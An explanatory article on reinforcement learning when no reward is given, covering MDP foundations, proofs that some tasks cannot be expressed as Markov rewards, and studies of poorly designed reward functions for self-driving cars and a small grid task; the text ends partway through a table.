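# Reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes when no reward signal is available

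## What the reward does in a Markov decision process, and what it means to lack one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that rates the step. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. The usual mathematical model of this problem, the Markov decision process (MDP), dates from operations research in the 1950s and assumes that somebody has supplied the reward before learning starts. Many tasks come without such a reward. People can recognise good driving, a clean backflip or a helpful answer, but they have no formula that scores these things step by step. Researchers have therefore developed methods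 that use something else in place of the reward, such as demonstrations, comparisons between pairs of attempts, or a period of exploration with no goal.

### The parts of the model

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by six parts:

- S, a set of states.
- A, a set of actions.
- T, the transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
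- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.
- D, the distribution from which the start state comes.
- R, the reward function, a rule that gives a number r(s, a) for each state and action, or for each state alone.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path the agent took to get there.

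A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs because of chance, so the value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Solving an MDP means finding a policy whose value is the highest possible in every state.

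Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a book-length overview of the field, explains that the discount keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and favours rewards that come soon. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

The best achievable values, written V∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

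The value of a state under the best policy, V∗, equals the reward for the best action now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. An agent that knows V∗ can act optimally by choosing, in each state, an action that maximizes this sum.

The reward appears explicitly only once in the equation, but V∗ on the right-hand side is itself a sum of later rewards. The transition probabilities determine how likely an action is to lead to each state, and the discount determines how much later rewards count. The standard algorithms either solve this equation or improve a policy directly, and all of them use the reward.

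| Method | What it does | What it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Sets V(s) to maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ], over and over | Transition probabilities and reward function |
| Policy iteration | Computes the value of the current policy, then switches to the better actions | Transition probabilities and reward function |
| Temporal-difference learning | Moves V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′) | Observed next state and observed reward |
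| Q-learning | Moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | Observed next state and observed reward |
| Policy gradient | Changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return | Trajectories with their rewards |

Model-based methods first learn the transitions and the reward function and then plan with both. An agent can learn the transitions without a reward, but it needs one to plan. This is clearest in policy iteration. For a fixed policy, the vector v of state values satisfies v = r + γTv, where r holds the reward of each state, T holds the transition probabilities under that policy, and γ is the discount factor. Solving for v gives v = (I − γT)⁻¹r. The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ depends only on the dynamics, the policy and the discount factor, so an agent could in principle learn it without a reward, but it would still need r to compute the values.

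### A choice between two rooms

For example, an agent might begin in a start state with two actions. "Left" leads to room L and "right" leads to room R, and the agent stays forever in the room it enters. The discount is 0.9 and the start state gives no reward. If each step in room L gives a reward of 1 and room R gives nothing, being in room L is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10. Room L is one step away from the start, so "left" is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and "right" is worth 0. If room R gives the reward instead, "left" is worth 0 and "right" is worth 9. The best action from the start changes from "left" to "right", although the states, actions, transitions and discount are the same.

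More generally, "left" is worth nine times the reward per step in room L, and "right" is worth nine times the reward per step in room R. The 9 comes from the dynamics and the discount. Which room has the higher reward is a separate fact that an agent can't learn by exploring and recording where the doors lead. If the reward is zero everywhere, both actions are worth 0, and so is every policy, including one that tosses a coin, so the maximum in the Bellman equation doesn't favor either action. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that every policy is optimal in any MDP with zero reward.

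An unknown reward leaves the agent worse off than a reward of zero, because the values are then undetermined. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the expected reward of a policy as "not identifiable" from a causal diagram if the reward function is unknown.

### Why the field takes the reward as given

Abbeel and Ng remark that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward function, rather than the policy or the value function, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* credits the phrase to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Their 2000 paper introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

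Two good arguments support the presupposition. A reward can be much shorter to write down than a policy. A policy for the board game Go must cover far too many positions to list, but the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A reward also transfers better to a changed environment, as the two rooms show. Suppose a builder swaps the corridors, so that "left" now leads to room R. The policy "go left" earned 9 before the swap and earns 0 after it. The reward function "one point per step in room L" needs no change, and an agent that solves the altered MDP with it will go right.

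But the argument applies to a reward function that someone has already written. Writing one can be hard, because a task that is short to describe in English may be very long to express as a function of states. Abbeel and Ng give the example of a driver, whose true reward is perhaps "personal happiness". A learning algorithm cannot use that phrase until someone has turned it into numbers computed from the positions and speeds of cars. Abbeel and Ng agree that writing a reward is often easier than writing a policy or a value function, but they doubt that it is easy.

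### MDP\R, and four ways to lack a reward

Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function, which leaves (S, A, T, γ, D). Zhao and colleagues use the same name for a version with a fixed number of steps instead of a discount, and write M ∪ r for the full MDP formed by adding a reward function r to the reward-free model M.

An environment can be fully known and still lack a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation by a language model as an MDP\R. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends the token to the text. The dynamics are deterministic and known exactly, but there is no built-in score for the finished text. An MDP\R still involves some human judgement because it keeps the discount, and Murphy leaves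 the choice of discount to the designer, "just like the design of the reward function".

The notation doesn't record why the reward is absent, and the reason matters for what to do about it.

A task may have no reward function that expresses it. The reward hypothesis, which Murphy quotes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal. A mild form of the problem occurs when one step doesn't contain enough information. In the video game Minecraft, it is hard to tell from a single state whether an agent has carried out the instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool", so the researchers who built the MineDojo simulator trained a model that scores the last several frames together. A longer memory helps in such cases, but a task that no reward function could express,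 however much the agent remembers, would be a more serious objection to the hypothesis.

More commonly, a suitable function plausibly exists but is too hard to write. To specify a reward for driving, a designer would have to put an exact weight on following distance, speed, lane changes and every other consideration. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could do this with confidence, even though both could drive. Sun and van der Schaar count acrobatic robot movements and the helpfulness of an answer among the things that are similarly hard to specify a reward for. A longer description of the task does not always help. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) reports that a language model given an extremely detailed description of the desired reward often wrote a function no better aligned with that reward than one written with no description.

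A reward can also exist without reaching the agent. For example, a supervisor might rate each of a robot's steps while in the room and then leave. The robot's actions are still as good or bad as before, but the learning rules in the table have no r to use for the steps taken after the supervisor leaves. The process that determines whether the agent sees the reward is called the monitor.

In the remaining case, the agent first explores without a goal, and someone later specifies a reward and expects a good policy without further exploration. This is easy in the two-room world, where an agent that has tried both doors can produce a good policy at once, whichever room is rewarded. In large environments, the agent has to decide what is worth learning without knowing how that knowledge will be used. Theorists call the data-gathering stage reward-free exploration, and Zhao and colleagues use it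 as a component of one of their algorithms.

### Sparse rewards are a different problem

A sparse reward is zero for almost all states and actions. Go is the standard example. The agent sees a reward at every move, but it is nearly always zero because a player who moves at random will hardly ever beat a competent opponent. The task is clear, but it is difficult to find the rare steps with a nonzero reward.

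Treating a missing reward as zero can reverse an agent's decision. Suppose room L gives a reward of 1 per step and room R gives 0.6, so that "left" has a value of 9 and "right" has a value of 5.4. If the agent sees the reward in room L only half of the time and records a zero whenever it sees nothing, it will calculate an average reward of 0.5 per step there. It will then value "left" at 4.5 and wrongly go right, and more data will only make it more confident in that choice.

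Remedies for sparse rewards often assume that a true reward exists. To speed up learning, reward shaping adds rewards for steps that look helpful, but careless shaping can change the task. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Shaping does not change the task if the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that scores states, because the shaped return then equals the original return plus a constant. This guarantee is about the original reward, so it does not apply when the designer has no reward to start with.

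Demonstrations can help an agent learn with or without a reward. Sun and van der Schaar note that the developers of AlphaGo, the Go program, used human games to start its training, while winning remained the measure of success. In imitation learning, the agent has only the demonstrations to learn what the task is.

### What it means for a reward to cost more than a policy

Some writers suggest that specifying the reward can take more resources than learning the policy. Learning a good policy for a fixed reward requires computation and interaction, meaning the steps an agent takes in a simulator or in the world. Specifying the reward requires designers' time, training runs to test candidate rewards, and, when nobody can write a formula, labels and demonstrations from people.

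Training runs used to find a reward are easily mistaken for part of learning the policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual practice as a loop in which the designer proposes a reward, trains a policy on it, evaluates the behaviour and revises the reward. Checks on the code can rule out some bad candidates, but properly testing a reward requires training an agent on it. The paper follows one round of Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward code, on a simulated robot that has to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and each was used in a training run of a million steps. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. A full search in the same paper takes 40 training runs. A designer who had the right reward from the start would have needed only one, which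 is a reason to count the other 39 as part of specifying the reward. This division isn't exact, because the search also produces a trained policy.

Using a language model to write the code saves designers time, but someone still has to check how the trained agents behave. Two of the paper's authors rated recordings of them. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are very few, but the researchers also scripted a robot that hops along facing backwards, and it earned a comparable score for "walking", which suggests that the fault lies in the reward and not in the raters' taste. Published comparisons of algorithms seldom report the time people spend on such checks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) is an exception. It includes a user study that tested whether a new metric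 would reduce the time practitioners spent choosing between reward functions, and surveyed their workload.

Methods can also reduce the need for one resource while relying on another. The technique in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* learns a reward without interacting with the environment, but it still needs people to supply preference labels. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inferring a reward is, in a certain sense, "not much harder" than ordinary reinforcement learning. They measure difficulty by the number of episodes, which in their analysis grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, and they don't count the cost of hiring the expert who provides the demonstrations.

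Hours, labels and steps of interaction can be compared only once someone puts a price on each, and those prices vary enormously. A million steps may be cheap in a simulator and out of the question on a hospital ward. The comparison also depends on how often the reward will be used. If a reward function trains only one policy, the whole cost of writing it counts against that policy, but if it transfers, a designer can spread the cost over every environment in which it still expresses the task.

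## Tasks that no reward function can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal, a single number at each step. If he is wrong, no reward function can express some tasks. Otherwise, a designer without a reward for a task hasn't found it yet, though finding it may be hard, as it is for driving.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to expect that a single number can express many goals. It can combine several aims by weighting them, and it can trade present gains against later ones. It can also come from a person pressing a thumbs-up button, which covers goals that people recognise but cannot define. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines the hypothesis with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational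 part of the ability to achieve goals. On this definition, if every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, make the different claim that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel rewarded only for minimising hunger still needs perception to recognise nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some social skill to mislead thieves. AlphaZero, a program trained to play Go with only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance attack and defence. Silver and colleagues call their claim "much stronger" than the observation that a designer can pick a reward to induce a chosen behaviour, because the abilities have to arise from rewards that do not specify them.

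TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) soon objected that the claim is nearly too vague to mean anything and rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, traces the claim to radical behaviourism and to the economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain. The charge of vagueness is fair, since almost any behaviour "subserves" some reward if one can choose the reward afterwards. But the dispute leaves Sutton's hypothesis open, because an agent could become intelligent by maximising one reward even if no reward function could express some other goals.

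### Two states and two actions

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to Sutton's hypothesis, small enough to check by hand. The environment has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, a and b. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent starts in state 1 and alternates between the states whichever action it takes. It has four deterministic policies, aa, ab, ba and bb, where the first letter is its action in state 1 and the second its action in state 2. The task is to choose different actions in the two states, so ab and ba are acceptable and aa and bb are not.

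A Markov reward function depends only on the current step, so the designer has four numbers to set: r(1,a), r(1,b), r(2,a) and r(2,b). Suppose some choice of these numbers makes both ab and ba optimal.

- ab must do at least as well as bb. They differ only in state 1, so r(1,a) ≥ r(1,b).
- ba must do at least as well as aa. They also differ only in state 1, so r(1,b) ≥ r(1,a).

Hence r(1,a) = r(1,b). Similarly, comparing ab with aa and ba with bb gives r(2,a) = r(2,b). The reward therefore does not depend on the action, and all four policies earn the same return, so no reward can make ab and ba the only optimal policies.

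The proof also works when the states don't alternate. In any MDP, a policy is optimal if its action in every state attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. If ab and ba are both optimal in both states, then actions a and b both attain the maximum in each state, so aa and bb are optimal too. If ab or ba never reaches state 2, changing its action there doesn't change its return, so an unacceptable policy ties with it. Abel and colleagues conclude that no choice of transitions or discount factor makes the task expressible.

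The reward scores each action separately, but the right action in state 2 depends on what the agent does in state 1. A more familiar task with the same structure is crossing a grid by picking one direction and always moving that way. Four policies are acceptable, and no reward based on position and move ranks just those four above all others.

A designer who would be content with any acceptable policy can choose a reward that makes one of them optimal. A reward of 1 for a in state 1, 1 for b in state 2 and 0 otherwise makes ab the only optimal policy. The same method works for any single deterministic policy, apart from its actions in states it never reaches. However, this reward ranks the other policies badly. The policy ba does the task perfectly but receives no reward, less than either unacceptable policy. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*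 (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) argues that the whole ranking matters in practice because training often stops short of the best policy, and a reward that is right only about the best policy may then be a poor guide.

### Three definitions of a task, and a test for each

Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies.
- A partial ordering of policies, which ranks some above others and may leave some unranked.
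- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

For each definition, they prove that some task has no Markov reward function, using the two-state task as the example each time. For trajectories, the designer ranks the two-step sequences "a then b" and "b then a" above "a then a" and "b then b". The returns of each pair add up to r(1,a) + r(1,b) + γ[r(2,a) + r(2,b)]. If both sequences in the first pair had higher returns than both in the second, the first pair's total would be larger, so no Markov reward function can produce this ranking.

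For a set of acceptable policies, the designer can require that all of them be optimal, or only that each have a higher value than every unacceptable policy. Rewards can express more tasks under the second requirement. For example, if the only unacceptable policy is bb, which chooses b in both states, a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b in both states ranks the other three policies above it, but any reward that gives those three equal value gives bb the same value. No reward can express the task of choosing different actions in the two states under either requirement.

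Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a reward function or shows that none exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. These numbers don't depend on the rewards, so a requirement such as "ab beats aa by at least ε" is a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. The procedure can therefore use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, to find the rewards that make the margin ε as large as possible. These rewards express the task if the largest margin is positive, and no reward function does if it is zero.

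In the two-state task, the program requires ab and ba to have equal values, at least ε above those of aa and bb. Adding the two inequalities gives

V(aa) + V(bb) + 2ε ≤ V(ab) + V(ba).

The values of aa and bb have the same sum as those of ab and ba, so ε cannot exceed zero.

The procedure runs in polynomial time, but its input can be very large. An environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, and a full ordering would include them all. The designer must also know the transition probabilities. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, finding a reward function for an ordering is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known.

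Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, which qualifies the argument that rewards transfer well.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less similar. People don't choose tasks at random, so these shares can't be used to estimate how often a designer will have this problem, but they do show that the two-state task isn't an isolated case.

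### The axioms that make the hypothesis true

Bowling and colleagues asked instead which goals a reward function can express. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A goal ranks one policy above another if, from some time onwards, it always ranks the first policy's distribution over histories above the second's. They prove that a Markov reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

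- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery between A and some C is at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
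- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for whole histories. The change in utility after each step can always serve as a reward, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence and gives u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), the step-by-step form that the standard algorithms need.

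The two-state task violates the fifth axiom. If the agent takes a in state 1, the designer prefers b to a in state 2, but if it takes b in state 1, the designer prefers a to b. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference but can't reverse it.

Some ordinary goals break the other axioms. For example, a taxi company might want the quickest possible journeys while using no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average.

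| Route | Minutes | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 40 | 10 |
| Motorway | 20 | 12 |
| Back streets | 50 | 6 |

If every trip takes the same route, the company prefers the main road because the motorway exceeds the budget. If half of all trips must use the back streets, combining them with the main road averages 45 minutes and 8 units, and combining them with the motorway averages 35 minutes and 9 units. Both are within budget, so the company now prefers the motorway. Independence rules out this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example of the same form, and a similar one in which a constraint violates continuity.

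The company could replace its budget with a penalty on energy use, which would be a valid reward, but no single penalty reproduces its choices. Any penalty above 10 minutes per unit favours the main road in both situations, and any lower penalty favours the motorway in both.

Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on values such as happiness and justice, which may have no common scale. A designer who combines both in one reward has to choose an arbitrary weight for each.

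Researchers disagree about what to conclude. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that scalar Markov rewards cannot express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks, and they reject the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues specify the goals for which it holds, rather than affirming or refuting it. Someone who thinks a coherent goal must satisfy the axioms can keep the hypothesis, but would then have to call the taxi company's budget incoherent, which seems hard to accept when such instructions are so common.

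### Aims that do not reduce to one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, use the point about conflicting aims to argue against Silver and colleagues. Animals have to satisfy hunger, thirst and the need for company while avoiding pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, so Vamplew and colleagues argue that one signal could not serve for both. They accept that a scalar reward can produce learning and imitation, but not that it can produce the full range of human social behaviour and language.

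Silver and colleagues would combine the aims in a weighted sum, which can miss reasonable compromises. For example, a designer might have three policies that score 10 for safety and 0 for speed, 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and 4 for each. With equal weights, the two extremes get 5 and the compromise gets 4. Unequal weights raise the score of one of the extremes, so no weighting selects the compromise. However, tossing a coin to choose between the extremes gives an average of 5 for both safety and speed, so missing the compromise is a problem only if the designer wants balance on every run.

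Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic goals, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. In general, no single number can represent such an ordering, which violates continuity. But in a finite environment with only deterministic policies, any two policies that differ in safety differ by at least some minimum amount, so a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking. Such a weighting no longer works when policies can randomise and safety can vary by arbitrarily small amounts.

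One remedy is a reward with several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by such a reward. For the two-state task, the designer could keep separate discounted counts of a and b and accept a policy only if both counts reach a minimum. Policies ab and ba pass, but aa and bb fail because each uses only one action. The designer then has to supply the minimum as well as the counts.

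### Adding memory to the state

Another solution is to keep the reward as a single number but change the state. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and several co-authors resolved the two-state task this way in 2022. The simplest version records what the agent did in state 1, so that state 2 splits into "2 after a" and "2 after b". The designer gives a reward of 1 for b in "2 after a" and for a in "2 after b", and 0 otherwise. The agent can then get the full reward starting with either action, but gets nothing if it repeats that action. The reward is Markov again because the state now includes the part of the history that the reward depends on.

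The repair works only within a single round, because the agent has no record of the previous round when it returns to state 1. Both actions there are equally good, so it could play ab in one round and ba in the next without losing any reward. If the task is to settle on one of the two policies and stick to it, the record has to go back to the first round. Longer records quickly multiply the number of states. A state that records 20 choices between two actions needs more than a million versions. This is partly why Abel and colleagues held the state space fixed in 2021.

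Memory fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. With a complete record of the past, any preference that satisfies the first four axioms can be expressed as a reward equal to the change in utility at each step. A reward still cannot express the taxi company's budget, because the budget limits an average over many possible trips, and a complete record of one trip contains no information about the others.

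A reward function can sometimes produce the best risk-averse policy without expressing the scoring rule that makes it best. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1, and the designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the chance result always gives a total of 1 and scores 1, but the agent has to remember that result. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of the fifth axiom and add the chance result to the state, after which a reward for reaching a total of 1 produces the best policy. This does not turn the scoring rule itself into a reward, because the rule still violates independence. It ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0, but it ranks an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, below a certain 0.

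*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves a similar limit for dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, in problems that already have a reward. With a fixed number of undiscounted steps and no added memory, these methods can maximise the expected value of a function of the return only if that function is the return itself or an exponential, up to scaling and shifting. This excludes goals such as keeping the total within a given range. Adding a "stock", a running account of past rewards, to the state removes the restriction that comes from time. A version of dynamic programming that tracks whole distributions of returns can then handle every objective that is indifferent to mixtures. This condition is much like independence, and roughly means that an option at least as good in every branch of a lottery must be at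 least as good in the lottery overall.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of several languages for expressing goals. On their account, the numbers have no meaning of their own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. They prove no new theorem, but they stress that Bowling and colleagues' result depends on choices of interpretation, such as comparing policies by the histories they eventually produce. They add that other choices remain to be explored.

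Other ways of specifying tasks have drawbacks too. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines, which switch between reward functions as a small automaton changes state, have the kind of memory that makes the two-state task expressible. But they cannot express some tasks that can be stated in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "always" and "eventually".

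## Reward functions written by hand for self-driving cars and for a small grid

A suitable reward function for driving plausibly exists, and engineers have to write one before they can train a car by reinforcement learning. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. They included all 13 papers on the subject that they found at leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, and six more from respected venues devoted to driving.

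Knox and colleagues arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 papers as "focus papers" and wrote to their authors for missing details, because only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a drive.

Thirteen of the 19 reward functions included shaping, and two more arguably did. Some designers rewarded the car for overtaking, and others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the wheel. These are rules of thumb about how good drivers behave, and they can lead to bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

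Eight of the 13 shaped rewards were in focus papers. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the reward for the actual aim or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged. Only one, about cars trained for a racing game, discussed the harm shaping could do. It reported that the cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

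### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues then compared the returns of three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten focus papers, since a crash appeared to be impossible in the tenth. They summed the rewards without discounting because they regard discounting in these papers as an aid to learning, not part of the task.

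Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table lists three of those seven, followed by the two that give parking the higher return.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
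| Town driving with a reward for speed (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and their later results agree with the larger figure.)

In the first row, the car receives a reward of 1 for each metre of progress, so half of a 1 km trip is worth 500. Crash damage ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.00002. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the reward only as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

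The CIRL reward subtracts 100 when the car hits a vehicle or a pedestrian, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 per second, which offsets the penalty in a sixth of a second. The designers may have compared the 100 with the 60 that the car gains in one step, whereas the agent maximises a sum over hundreds of steps.

One of the seven reward functions was for the racing game, where safety matters less. The returns also depend on assumptions about the length and speed of each trip, but different assumptions would seldom change their order. Under the CIRL reward, for example, driving for about two seconds and then crashing has a higher return than parking.

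### How large the crash penalty has to be

A reward function that scores parking above a guaranteed crash can still score driving above parking when the risk of a crash is far too high. Knox and colleagues test for this by finding the crash rate at which driving and parking have the same expected return.

Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses c if it crashes. Parking earns 0, a full trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns 5 − c.

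- With c = 3, the crash earns 5 − 3 = 2. This is more than parking earns, so the best policy is to set off even if a crash is certain.
- With c = 10, the crash earns −5. One full trip and two crashes add up to zero, the same as parking. The car has then driven 20 km and crashed twice, so driving breaks even at one crash per 10 km.
- With c = 500,000, driving breaks even at one crash per 500,000 km.

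The car earns 1 per kilometre, so when c is above 5, it breaks even if it crashes once every c kilometres.

The junction reward in the table works the same way. A successful crossing is worth 1.8 more than waiting, and a crash is worth 9.1 less, so about five successes make up for one crash. If each crossing is 20 metres long, this allows one crash every 0.11 km. The reward for driving through a crowd is stricter, at about 25 successes per crash, or one crash every 1.02 km.

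Knox and colleagues compared these distances with rough estimates for American drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would be acceptable. This implies roughly one crash per 2,000 km for the drunk teenager and roughly one per 75,000 km for a sober one, whose risk they take to be 37 times lower.

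Comparing crash rates by distance is harsh on rewards for tasks that consist of a single dangerous manoeuvre 20 or 40 metres long. But the rewards are still inadequate when crashes are counted per attempt, since one crash in every six crossings would be unacceptable at any junction.

With a huge penalty for crashing, the car may never learn to drive. An untrained agent crashes on almost every outing, so it learns to stand still. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or add shaping openly and carefully. They also point out that reducing the penalty is not a lasting solution, because a penalty small enough to get an untrained agent moving is too small to restrain it once it drives well.

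They propose setting the true penalty at the level that real roads require, but starting training with a much smaller one and raising it in stages to the true value. By the end of training, the agent is maximising the true reward. This seems right in principle, but they did not test it and leave a demonstration to future work.

Someone also has to choose c, which means deciding how much useful driving is worth one crash. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. Government agencies already do this for small risks of death, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Comfort and inconvenience to other road users would need prices too.

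Even the reward of 1 per kilometre is questionable. A taxi that always stops halfway earns 5 per trip, the same average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but most passengers would much prefer the second.

### Tuning until the car drives well

Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of things to encourage and discourage, then changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with the agent's driving.

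This process does remove some faults. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, such as a car that circles forever to collect reward for progress, and they suggest that designers had noticed such loopholes and removed them by tuning. They worry about faults that don't appear in the designer's own tests. A reward tuned on one algorithm and a short training run may work badly with another algorithm or a longer run, and it gives the first algorithm an unfair advantage in any comparison.

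They consider trial and error legitimate when a designer is tuning shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward, or revising the true reward because watching the agent has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is.

### Four numbers for a hungry and thirsty agent

Driving has no agreed score for a good drive, so it is hard to measure how often trial and error leads to a wrong reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues instead used a small task with a known score. They first surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 practitioners design reward functions this way for the small task.

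The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares with some walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

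Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could all have used a reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. This reward matches the score exactly, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy for it and comparing that policy's score with the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, failed to encode the task.

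One participant, P25, submitted these numbers:

| State | Reward that matches the score | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
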